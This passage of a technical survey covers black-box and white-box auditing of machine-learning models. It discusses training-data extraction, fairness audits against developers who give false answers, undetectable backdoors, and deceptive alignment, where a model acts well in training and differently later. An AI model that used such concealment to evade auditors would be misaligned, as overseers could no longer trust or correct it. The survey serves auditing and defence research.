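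Some early membership tests looked more accurate than they were because of how researchers chose the non-members, the documents known to be absent from the training data. They used documents published after training ended, so the non-members were newer than the members, and a program that looked for recent dates and names could separate the two groups without querying the model. If such a program does as well as the membership test, the test's result is not evidence about the model. A sound evaluation sets documents aside at random before training, which requires the developer's help or a model with public training data.

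When a well-designed test can't distinguish members from non-members, the auditor learns that the test doesn't work on this model, not that a particular document was absent from the training data. A positive result is also weak evidence unless the false-positive rate is very low. If 1 in 1,000 candidate documents was in the data, a test that flags every member and 1 percent of non-members will flag about ten non-members for every member.

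### Extracting training data

Extraction gives stronger evidence, because the model outputs the training text itself. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered examples that developers had used to teach models to follow instructions and solve problems. Chat models use markers to separate the user's turns from their own, and developers normally introduce these markers only in the later stages of training. Barbero and colleagues gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it generated a question a user might ask, followed by an answer.

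They did this a million times with OLMo 2 13B, whose developers published its 939,000 instruction examples, and then searched those examples for the closest match to each output. One output was a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same question and correct answer as a training example but different wrong options. The two texts had a similarity of 0.70 when measured by the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other, which is well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorisation. Their similarity was 0.986 when measured with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar.

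Using an embedding threshold of 0.95, *Extracting alignment data in open models* estimates that matching characters misses at least nine-tenths of the memorised examples. From this, the paper's summary for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML claims that models leak at least ten times more training data than previously believed. That claim goes further than the evidence, which mainly compares two ways of scoring one model's outputs.

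Two texts are also more likely to match in meaning by chance than to match word for word. A model that has learned to write school arithmetic problems might produce a near-copy of one it never saw. Barbero and colleagues chose the 0.95 threshold by inspecting examples, and outputs generated without the user marker already had an average score of 0.857. In the arithmetic example, the stronger evidence of memorisation is that both texts write 12³ as "(12)3", apparently because the original had lost its formatting.

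The method also recovered questions used in reinforcement learning, some of them word for word. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. The recovery surprised the researchers because this process doesn't directly train a model to reproduce the questions. For some questions, the probability the model assigned to the text rose from 10^−11 before this training to 10^−5 after it.

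An auditor without the training data cannot match outputs against it, and so could not tell which of a million plausible texts the model had memorised. But a publisher could compare the outputs with its own books, and a benchmark's designers could search them for their test questions. Anyone using the method must also control the markers, which closed services normally insert themselves.

Failing to extract a document is poor evidence that it was absent from the training data. Only some of OLMo's training examples closely matched any of a million of the model's outputs. Examples with similar texts elsewhere in the training data were much more likely to appear, so a unique document may not show up in the outputs even if the model was trained on it.

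### Auditing differential privacy

Some developers limit in advance what a model can reveal about any one record by adding random noise during training. The guarantee is called differential privacy. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[result in S | first data set] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in S | second data set] + δ,

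where δ is a very small number. The smaller ε is, the less one record can change the model. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, a membership test with a false-positive rate of 1 percent can detect at most 2.7 percent of members.

An auditor can check the claim by reversing this argument. They train many models with a chosen record and many without it, then try to tell from each model's answers which kind it is. If the test flags a fraction t of the models trained with the record and a fraction f of the others, then

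ε ≥ ln((t − δ)/f).

A test that flags 60 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second shows that ε is at least ln 6, or about 1.8. If the developer promised an ε of at most 1, that promise is false, perhaps because of a bug in the code that adds the noise.

These audits require a lot of computation because each trained model counts as only one observation. Suppose the auditor trains 200 models, half of them with the record, and classifies every one correctly. At 95 percent confidence, each true error rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent, so the auditor can conclude only that ε is at least 3.3. With 2,000 models and no mistakes, the bound rises to 5.6. Auditors have obtained nearly tight estimates from answers alone, but only by training hundreds of models and using statistical assumptions about how the noise affects the results. Training that many models is feasible for small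 image classifiers but not for a large language model.

Such an audit is black-box only in the sense that the auditor ignores each model's weights. The auditor must also control the training, because ε describes the training procedure and cannot be measured by sampling one finished model's answers. An audit that finds only a low bound does not confirm the developer's promise, since a better-chosen record or a stronger test might have produced a higher one. Confirming it requires a mathematical proof about the training procedure and a check that the code implements that procedure.

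## Auditing a developer who can change the answers

An auditor's estimate describes the model that answered the queries, which may not be the model that users get. The developer can answer honestly and replace the model after the audit, or give the auditor different answers from those users get. The auditor can respond by choosing queries that leave the developer less freedom, by asking for information besides the answers, or by binding the developer to one model.

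### The models that fit the answers

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study a developer who answers honestly and then replaces the model. The auditor keeps the queries and answers, so the new model has to give the same answers to those queries, or the auditor could repeat them and notice. The auditor also knows what type of model the developer uses, such as a linear classifier, which limits the candidates to a class H. If the model h answered the queries in a set S, the consistent models are

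H(h, S) = {h′ in H : h′(x) = h(x) for every x in S}.

Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof to within ε if its estimate is within ε of the true value for every model consistent with the developer's answers. The diameter of this set of models is the largest difference in the audited property between any two of them. If the diameter is at most 2ε, the auditor can meet this standard by reporting the midpoint between the lowest and highest possible values.

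Suppose a lender's model decides on a million people, 500,000 in each of two groups. An auditor wants to estimate the demographic parity gap, the first group's approval rate minus the second's. The auditor queries the model about 5,000 randomly chosen people from each group, and it approves half of each sample. By the usual sampling calculation, the model that answered has a gap within about two percentage points of zero.

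Now suppose the model is flexible enough to give any answers for the other 990,000 people. The developer could switch to a model that approves everyone else in the first group and rejects everyone else in the second. The approval rates would then be 99.5 percent and 0.5 percent, a gap of 0.99. Favouring the second group instead would give a gap of −0.99, so the diameter is 1.98 out of a possible 2.

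A lender that rejected almost an entire group would soon attract attention. But much smaller changes are also consistent with the answers. The developer can open a ten-point gap by changing the decisions for only 50,000 of the 990,000 people.

Choosing different people to query barely helps the auditor. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) considers an auditor who can use every query on someone whose decision the developer would want to change. If there are N such people, B queries and s people in the larger group, the developer can still widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s. In the lender's case, N and s are both 500,000 and B is 10,000, so the bound is 0.98. Reducing it to zero would take 500,000 queries, half the population. An auditor who also needs the sample to reflect the model's current gap is worse off, because some queries must go to other people.

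### Choosing queries when the type of model is known

A restrictive class changes the result. If the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone above some income and nobody below it, they can find the cut-off by repeated halving. Twenty queries are enough to find it among a million possible incomes. The cut-off determines every other decision, so the diameter is zero.

Yan and Zhang extend this idea to any finite class H by treating the audit as a game. At each turn the auditor picks an input, and an opponent picks the least helpful answer that some model in H could still give. Cost(H) is the number of turns an auditor playing optimally needs to bring the diameter down to 2ε, and no deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer. But finding the best moves is computationally hard. Under a standard complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm can even approximate Cost(H) to within a factor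 of 0.3 ln |H|.

Their practical algorithm avoids computing Cost(H):

1. A learning procedure uses the answers so far to guess the developer's model.
2. The auditor builds a list of test inputs. They train two models that agree with the guess on the whole list, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest. If the two gaps differ by more than 2ε, the auditor adds inputs on which at least one of the two models disagrees with the guess, and trains again.
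3. Once the two gaps are close enough, the auditor sends the list to the developer. If every answer matches the guess, the auditor reports the midpoint of the two gaps. If not, the learning procedure makes a new guess and the process starts again.

With probability 1 − δ, the number of queries is at most on the order of

Cost(H) × M × log(|H|M/δ) × log |X|,

where M is the largest number of wrong guesses the learning procedure can make and |X| is the number of possible inputs. A simple procedure that discards at least half of the candidates after each mistake has M = log₂ |H|. For the classifier with a billion 8-bit weights considered earlier, M alone would be 8 billion, so the bound would be useless for a population of a million.

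The second step uses no queries but a lot of computation, since each pass requires training two models that must match the guess exactly on the list. Yan and Zhang tested the algorithm on logistic regression, a simple linear model, with two small datasets and 20 to 120 queries. For every number of queries tested, the algorithm left a smaller diameter than random sampling or a standard active-learning method. Logistic regression takes moments to train, whereas a training run of a large language model can take weeks.

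### Models that can fit any answers

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, examined whether all this computation buys the auditor anything when the model is flexible. They prove that if H contains every possible function, the diameter is

2 − (share of the first group queried + share of the second group queried),

whatever the answers were. For the lender this gives 2 − (0.01 + 0.01) = 1.98, as before. An answer about one person carries no information about anyone else, so an auditor has no reason to prefer one member of a group to another. Random sampling, with the right number of people from each group, is therefore as good as any other strategy, including those that adapt to earlier answers. The same formula applies when the auditor doesn't know what type of model the developer uses, because any function is then possible.

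Real models can't fit every function, so Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to models that can memorise up to some number of arbitrary answers and still predict well elsewhere, as large networks often can. For these models they prove only a lower bound on the diameter, which doesn't by itself establish their conclusion that random sampling is again the best strategy.

They also measured diameters for linear models, small neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees, across about 500 combinations of model and settings. On two of the three datasets, the most flexible models had diameters close to 2 even after the auditor had queried a tenth of the data. The settings that predicted best on new data mostly had small diameters, so a developer who only wants an accurate model may be easy to audit. But a developer who wants more freedom can switch to the setting that is hardest to audit,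 which in most cases reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The experiments covered only small models for tabular data, and nobody has a comparable measurement for large language models in this framework.

### Explanations

The auditor can ask the developer to explain each answer. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows when this reduces the number of queries. The paper studies feature sensitivity, which is whether changing one feature, such as an applicant's postcode, can ever change the decision. Without explanations, an auditor can query random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the feature matters for one pair in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs for a 95 percent chance of finding one where it does.

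A counterfactual explanation gives the closest input that would have received a different answer. For a linear classifier, one query for such an explanation is enough to show whether the model uses a given feature. The shortest way to the decision boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature with zero weight doesn't change. Suppose the model rejects an applicant, and the closest application it would accept has a higher income and less debt but the same postcode. The postcode then has no weight in the model.

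Other explanations help less. An "anchor" describes a region around the input in which the answer stays the same. In the worst case, the auditor learns nothing from the region beyond the answer itself, and the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of features, as it does without explanations. For a decision tree, the explanation can be the sequence of tests that led to the answer, and the auditor may then need about as many queries as the tree has nodes. In experiments, both kinds of explanation reduced the number of queries well below these worst cases.

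All these guarantees assume that the explanations are true. An auditor can check a counterfactual in part by submitting it as a query to see whether the answer changes. But that doesn't prove that no closer input would also change the answer, and the one-query audit depends on having the closest one.

### False answers during the audit

A developer who can recognise audit queries may answer them falsely. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's public advertisement library. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. As a result, the platform looked better in the regulators' searches than it did to users.

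If the auditor can also use the service as an ordinary customer, tests of model identity can compare the answers given to the auditor with those given to customers. Otherwise, the auditor needs independent knowledge of what honest answers would look like. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) model this knowledge as a private set of inputs with known correct labels. The auditor flags the developer as dishonest if the developer's answers disagree with too many of the labels.

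The auditor has to keep its labels private, because a developer who knows exactly which answers the auditor would accept as plausible can choose a set that is both plausible and fair. Even private labels don't help if they show no gap between the groups, because false answers that reduce the gap then tend to move closer to the labels and look more honest than the real ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that in this case the auditor never catches a developer who makes the smallest change needed to look fair.

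Experiments tested the method on US census data and photographs of celebrities, with 100 to 5,000 queries. Developers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points without being detected. For the easiest task, deciding whether a person in a photograph is smiling, the gap they could hide shrank to zero as the number of queries grew. In the other cases, they could still hide some gap at every query budget. An honest developer's model makes many mistakes on harder tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate many disagreements, and false answers can go unnoticed among them.

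Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, instead treat false answers as noise. Their auditor asks for comparisons between members of different groups and learns the pattern of those comparisons, not the whole model. The guarantee still holds if the developer falsifies each comparison with a probability below one half, but the auditor needs more queries. It doesn't cover a developer who falsifies every comparison that matters. Ajarra and Basu also argue that the method protects the developer's model from copying, because choosing questions that would identify the model is NP-complete. However, NP-completeness only shows that the problem is hard in the worst case.

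The 2026 protocol by Godinot and colleagues hides which answers the auditor will use:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate inputs.
2. The developer records an answer for every candidate and sends the auditor a short digest that prevents later changes to the record.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers for a random subset. Each request is encrypted, and the developer's computer processes it without revealing to the developer which answer it returns.
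4. The auditor computes the gap and checks a few planted inputs whose real answers they already know, for instance from using the public service.

One retrieval from a database of 128 kibibytes, which can hold a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond, not counting the setup. At that speed, the 10,000 answers in the lender's audit would take about 11 seconds. One retrieval from a database of 8 gibibytes took 3.6 seconds.

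The gain in security is less certain. In an ordinary audit of 400 people, half from each group, a developer can hide one percentage point of excess gap by changing two answers. If the auditor plants five inputs and the developer has an 80 percent chance of failing to recognise each one, the auditor notices the changes about 2 percent of the time. If the developer must answer for 2,000 candidates without knowing which 400 count, the paper's formula gives 220 changed answers, and the auditor notices 37 percent of the time. That many changes are sure to give the developer at least a 95 percent chance of passing, but fewer might be enough. A developer who accepts roughly even odds of failing needs only about ten changes, which lowers the chance of detection to 2 percent.

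### Binding the developer to one model

The digest in that protocol fixes a list of answers that may already be false. A stronger remedy is to fix the model with a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the developer can't later present different weights that match it. Once the developer has committed, only one model is possible and the diameter is zero. The lender's 10,000 random answers then support an estimate to within two percentage points, if the auditor knows that the committed model produced them.

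The auditor must choose the tests after receiving the commitment. Otherwise the developer could train a flexible model to do well on those tests and then commit to it.

To show that the answers come from the committed model without handing over its weights, the developer needs a proof that takes less computation to check than running the model. Random checks make such proofs possible. Much of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims to have multiplied two tables, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Repeating the work takes a billion individual multiplications. The auditor can instead multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes about three million. A false claim passes this check at most half the time, so it passes all 20 of 20 independent checks less than once in a million attempts.

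In an interactive proof, the auditor sends random challenges that the developer must answer consistently. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2021) applies this method to the claim that training produced a model nearly as accurate as the best in some class. The auditor can easily measure the model's own accuracy, but it is harder to rule out a better model in the class. According to Yan and Zhang's summary of the results, checking such a claim takes fewer resources than learning a model from scratch for some classes and just as many for others.

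A zero-knowledge proof convinces the auditor that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. An audit based on one could run as follows:

1. The developer commits to the model's weights.
2. The auditor chooses the test inputs, or the two sides record queries from real use.
3. The developer commits to the answers and proves that the committed model produced them.
4. The developer proves that the gap computed from those answers is below an agreed threshold.

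*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) gives a procedure for the last step. The auditor holds a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each query and its answer. The developer commits to four counters, which track the size of each of the two groups and the number of positive outcomes in each, and updates the committed counters with every query. The final proof shows that the two groups' rates of positive outcomes differ by less than the threshold. If the rates were 52 and 50 percent and the threshold five percentage points, the auditor would learn that the developer had passed, but not the rates.

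These proofs must cover the model's arithmetic for every query, so the computation grows with the model's size and the number of tests. Godinot and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that such cryptographic audits can add significant computation and need the developer's active cooperation. Secure hardware, which can certify what program it is running, avoids much of that computation but requires the auditor to trust the manufacturer. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues noted in 2025 that cryptographic audits had not yet been adopted.

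A valid proof shows that the committed model gave these answers and that the arithmetic on them is correct, but not that users receive the same model. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* therefore works with queries from actual use. The proof also can't correct a false record of someone's sex or race, or make up for an unrepresentative set of tests. A lender could prove that its approval rates for men and women are within five percentage points of each other while its model rejects nearly everyone over 60. The model could also contain a backdoor that none of the tests triggered.

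## Properties that no efficient test can detect

When a developer commits to one model and hands over its weights, the auditor has a complete description of that model. The weights determine the model's output for every input, and therefore whether it has a backdoor. Cryptographic results show that the auditor may still have no efficient way to find out whether it does. This limit is strictest when the auditor has to judge the model as a whole. An auditor can sometimes do better by judging one input at a time, or by trying to make the model safe without checking whether anyone tampered with it.

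### Models that look alike to every efficient auditor

Suppose a fair coin decides whether an auditor receives a clean model or a backdoored one. The two kinds are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time test can guess the result of the flip with a probability more than negligibly above one half, where a negligible amount is one that shrinks faster than one over any power of the problem's size. An auditor with unlimited time might still tell the models apart every time. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, uses this standard to define an undetectable backdoor.

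When no efficient test can tell two models apart, efficient estimates of their risk are also limited, because a good estimate could be used as a test. If the two models' risks differ by Δ, every efficient estimate has an expected error of at least Δ/4, minus a negligible amount. The earlier two-model bound gives the same limit for an auditor whose observations carry no information, but here it applies even if the auditor has read every weight.

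Proofs that two models are indistinguishable depend on unproven assumptions. The most basic is that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient method can take a typical output and find an input that produces it. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a candidate, because nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

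A stronger tool is an indistinguishability obfuscator, an efficient procedure that rewrites a program without changing what it does. If two programs have equal length and behave identically, no efficient test can tell which of them the rewritten version came from. For example, one program might always return 0, while another returns the remainder when x(x + 1) is divided by 2, which is also always 0. Once the programs are the same length, the obfuscator hides which method the original used. This guarantee doesn't cover programs that differ on even one input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) reports that cryptographers constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied assumptions.

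Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect. This holds for any model if the auditor has only black-box access, and for certain kinds of model even if the auditor has the weights and training data. Quanta Magazine (2023) noted that, to achieve this rigour, the work focused on relatively simple models.

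### A game between an attacker and a defender

An auditor who can't judge a whole model might still judge each input when it arrives, before acting on the model's answer. Christiano and colleagues turned this task into a game about a class F of functions that read n bits and return 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
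2. Chance picks the trigger, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender sees the function's code and the input that came with it, knows ε, and can run the function on further random inputs. The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, so guessing wins half the time. If the attacker's f* breaks the rule in step 3, the defender can't lose on it. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

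The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger, because otherwise detection could be impossible with any amount of computation. For example, if each function returns 1 on one hidden input and 0 elsewhere, and all inputs are equally likely, an attacker who already knew the trigger could let f return 1 there and let f* return 1 at some other random place. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would then almost always receive a function with a hidden input, plus an unrelated input on which it returns 0. Under the actual rules, f almost certainly returns 0 on the trigger, so f* has to return 1 there, and the defender can reject any input on which its function returns 1.

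### Defence with unlimited computation

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of functions is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that approve every loan applicant above some income cut-off form a class with VC dimension 1. A cut-off can be chosen to approve or reject any one applicant, but no cut-off approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post about the same paper.

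If the VC dimension is d and the defender has unlimited time, Christiano and colleagues show that the best possible chance of winning lies between

1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2,

where one half replaces either value if it falls lower. With d = 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5 percent of the time. If the attacker may change one answer in 999, the defender can do no better than guess on the worst distributions. That is an information limit.

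The defender relearns the function from small samples of its answers. In the example, each sample has about 200,000 random inputs, and at least four samples in five contain no altered answer. A predictor built from 200,000 unaltered answers is wrong on at most 0.5 percent of random inputs. The defender builds many predictors from separate samples and rejects the suspect input if the majority prediction differs from the function's answer. The samples have to be small because a predictor built from a sample large enough to include altered answers could also learn the backdoor.

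When ε is too large, the attacker wins by taking d inputs that the class can label in any way, giving them random labels, and flipping the trigger's label. The labels are exactly as random after the flip as before, so no test can detect the change.

Instead of relearning, the defender can draw one random function near the given one and compare the two on the suspect input. The probability of drawing a function falls exponentially with how often it disagrees with the given one. This method's guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues think the method is more promising for real models, because an approximation that takes little compute might start from the existing weights instead of training from scratch.

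### Defence in limited time

The predictor used in the unlimited defence takes exponential time. If a class is efficiently PAC-learnable, an efficient learner can replace that predictor, and the rest of the argument still holds. Every such class is therefore efficiently defendable, provided ε is below a threshold that shrinks polynomially with the size of the problem and the confidence required.

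A class of functions can also be defendable without being efficiently learnable. One example is a set of 2^n random functions on n bits. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* that nearly matches f, and a defender who accepts everything wins. No efficient learner can predict these functions. The example is contrived, since evaluating each function requires a random table too large to store. AISI lists finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable as a central open problem. Christiano and colleagues suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

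Decision trees give a more natural case where defence is at least faster than learning. A decision tree checks input bits one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count how many different bits the tree checks on the suspect input, and reject the input if there are too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants to win 99 percent of the time. A leaf that the tree reaches after checking k different bits receives a fraction 2^(−k) of all inputs. Leaves that each receive at most one input in 100,000 together receive at most 1 percent, so a random input rarely reaches one. The trigger also rarely reaches such a leaf in the original tree. But the original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, and these inputs make up at least the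 product of the two leaves' fractions. If ε is below 1 in 10 billion and the original leaf receives more than 1 in 100,000 inputs, the backdoored leaf receives less than 1 in 100,000. The defender therefore rejects an input if the tree checks 17 or more different bits of it. This takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no sample of other inputs.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it looks at how the function computes its answer. They also give an example where a simple version fails. Two logical formulas differ only on one input, the trigger, yet every gate in the backdoored formula receives each pattern of inputs at least one time in eight. A defender looking for unusual activity inside the formula would therefore find none on the trigger, unless they first rewrote the formula in a more revealing way.

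If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist, defence fails for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker can choose two circuits that differ only on the trigger, and no efficient defender wins noticeably more than half the time, even when given the full code and the trigger. Roughly, the original circuit's answers look random, so one changed answer doesn't stand out, and obfuscation hides the code's special treatment of that input. The limit is purely computational, since a defender with unlimited time would almost always win because ε is 2^(−n) while the VC dimension grows only polynomially.

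### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe defences that never try to detect a backdoor. They compare these to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none, and they credit the analogy to Or Zamir. They start from a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 20, and has the program compute 37 + 20, 45 − 20 and then 57 + 25. All three steps are correct at least about 55 percent of the time, so a majority vote over many random numbers is very likely to give the right answer, even though the user never learns which inputs were faulty.

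The same idea works for a model if the function it approximates has enough structure. Suppose a house's price is close to a linear function of n features. To price a suspect house, the defender picks two other points on a straight line with it, chosen so that each, taken alone, is a typical random input. A usable model is accurate on nearly all such inputs, so both predicted prices are probably good. The defender extends the line through these two prices to the suspect house, repeats this several times and takes the median.

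The number of queries doesn't grow with n, and the defender needs no labelled data. Learning the linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. The drawback is a loss of precision. With 100 features, guaranteeing an answer within one unit of the truth requires the model to be accurate to 1/2,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs. The attacker can still steer the answer within that one unit. A refined version prevents the attacker from pushing the answer systematically up or down, if the noise in the real data isn't malicious.

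For some yes-or-no tasks, Goldwasser and colleagues can clean the whole model at once. Their method works when all inputs are equally likely and the correct answer depends on only a few input bits or on a shallow decision tree. The correct answer is then a weighted sum of a limited number of parities, each with a substantial weight. An accurate model must contain the same parities, whatever else the attacker did to it. The defender finds them by querying the model and sets their weights with fresh labelled data, so the attacker has no influence over the result.

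These guarantees depend on the task's structure and on the model's average accuracy. A defender can check the accuracy on a random sample, but usually has to assume that the task has the right structure. An older defence averages the model's answers over small changes to the input. It makes the riskier assumption that the model is mostly right near the suspect input, where an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood with hardly any effect on overall accuracy.

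The two theories of defence protect against different attackers. Christiano and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses the task but the trigger is random, while Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses the input but not the task. The method of Goldwasser and colleagues also needs only black-box access, so obfuscating the weights does not block it. However, nobody has shown that the right answers to questions people ask a language model are close to a linear function or a short sum of parities. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

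### Spending more computation on suspect inputs

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, compare mitigation and detection for a defender who trained the model honestly and faces an attacker who can only choose its inputs. The defender succeeds on a batch of inputs by answering most of them correctly (mitigation) or by flagging them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs (detection).

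Every classification task that takes little enough computation to learn provably allows either a single attack that fools every defender using less than roughly the square root of the attacker's computation, or a single defence that withstands every attacker using less than roughly the square root of the defender's. Gluch et al. showed earlier, in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, that tasks of bounded VC dimension allow a defence against all attackers.

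In tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text, a defender can sometimes mitigate attacks that it cannot detect. Gluch and colleagues construct a task in which the defender spends about S steps on training and then publishes a fixed model and a flagging rule. Whatever model and rule the defender publishes, some attacker with fewer than S steps can fool the model without setting off the rule. But if the defender may spend roughly √S more steps after seeing the inputs, it can withstand every attacker with about S steps. The flagging rule is no better than before, so the defender must be answering correctly on the attacks that escape it.

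The proof assumes several advanced forms of cryptography, and its task was invented only for the proof. The result agrees with experiments cited by Gluch and colleagues, in which language models resisted attacks better when they used more computation on each answer. It does not directly cover models whose trainer was dishonest.

### Models produced by ordinary training

The hardness theorems assume an attacker who deliberately builds cryptographic structure into a model. The Alignment Research Center thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the circuits in its impossibility proof.

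The preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples cannot install a backdoor whose trigger rule no efficient learner can learn. Suppose 1,000 labelled examples are enough to install a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of examples can then learn the rule by training a model on them and watching when the backdoor fires. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded. When finding the secret required solving the learning-with-rounding problem, both did no better than chance.

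If deliberately chosen labels can't teach a model such a rule, ordinary data seems unlikely to do it by accident. But Kaneko's defender has labelled triggers, and an auditor who has never seen the backdoor activate does not. A secret password, for example, is easy to learn from examples that contain it but very hard to guess without them. Kaneko notes that detecting a backdoor is a separate problem. The theorem also doesn't cover developers who edit the weights directly.

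AISI asks whether the hardness results survive if a model is a small circuit that calls learned rules, a structure that training might produce. Researchers may come to understand how such a model combines its parts without understanding each part. AISI also asks whether any nontrivial version of this setting makes "eliciting bad contexts" possible, which means using the information inside a model to construct situations in which it would misbehave. Even if one does, a backdoor could remain undetected in the learned rules themselves.

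These limits may also matter when there is no attacker. The Alignment Research Center studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. It argues that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense, since most networks remain largely unreadable to the people who study them. An auditor could therefore have no practical way to find a mechanism even if nobody had encrypted it.

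On this view, the defences apply to deceptive models no better than the impossibility proofs do. A deceptive model that disagreed with a well-behaved one on many more than one input in d would probably do so during training, which would correct it. The remaining disagreements are rare enough for a defender with unlimited computing power to win the game. But that defender relies on the trigger being chosen at random, while a deceptive model would choose when to act differently by reasoning about whether it was still in training. Relearning the model from its own answers could also reproduce the deception. The Center has more hope for mechanistic defences, although it has few examples of them, and for auditors who can observe training. Its hope for these auditors comes from its circuit construction, where the trigger would be easy to detect with the attacker's secret key.

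## The computational cost of reading properties from weights

Reading properties from weights can be computationally hard even when nobody has obfuscated the network. This applies to proving that a network never fails, explaining a single decision, and searching for the neurons behind a behaviour.

### Exact verification

A verification problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs that describes a failure. Solving it means determining whether any input that meets the input condition produces an output that meets the output condition. For a network that advises pilots, the input condition might be that another aircraft is close and on a collision course, and the output condition that the network reports no conflict.

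Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is easy to check. They showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and the task is to find out whether all the clauses can hold together. Take two clauses:

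(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not a" becomes 1 − a. If the three terms of a clause add up to s, the clause gets the score 1 − max(0, 1 − s). This is 0 when all three terms are false and exactly 1 otherwise, even if two or three are true. Adding the two scores gives a network with two ReLU neurons:

f(a, b, c) = 2 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) − max(0, a + b − c − 1).

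If a and b are 1 and c is 0, the second clause fails and the network outputs 1. If only a is 1, both clauses hold and it outputs 2. So the network can output 2 exactly when some assignment satisfies both clauses. Eight assignments are easy to check by hand, but the same construction turns 400 clauses on 100 variables into a network with a few hundred neurons. A verifier that was efficient on every such network would solve 3-SAT efficiently, which nobody knows how to do.

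Real networks also accept inputs between 0 and 1, and setting every variable to ½ would give every clause a full score. Katz and colleagues add extra neurons to prevent this, but as printed, these neurons allow every value from 0 to 1. The proof is easy to repair with two neurons per variable that compute max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x), the distance of x from ½. Requiring this distance to be ½ leaves only 0 and 1.

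### What verifiers can handle

Once an auditor fixes which neurons are active, a ReLU network becomes linear, and standard methods can quickly check whether it has a given property. But n neurons have up to 2^n combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues built a tool that fixes a neuron's state only when the search requires it. In 2017 they used it to prove several properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, including that the networks always output "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

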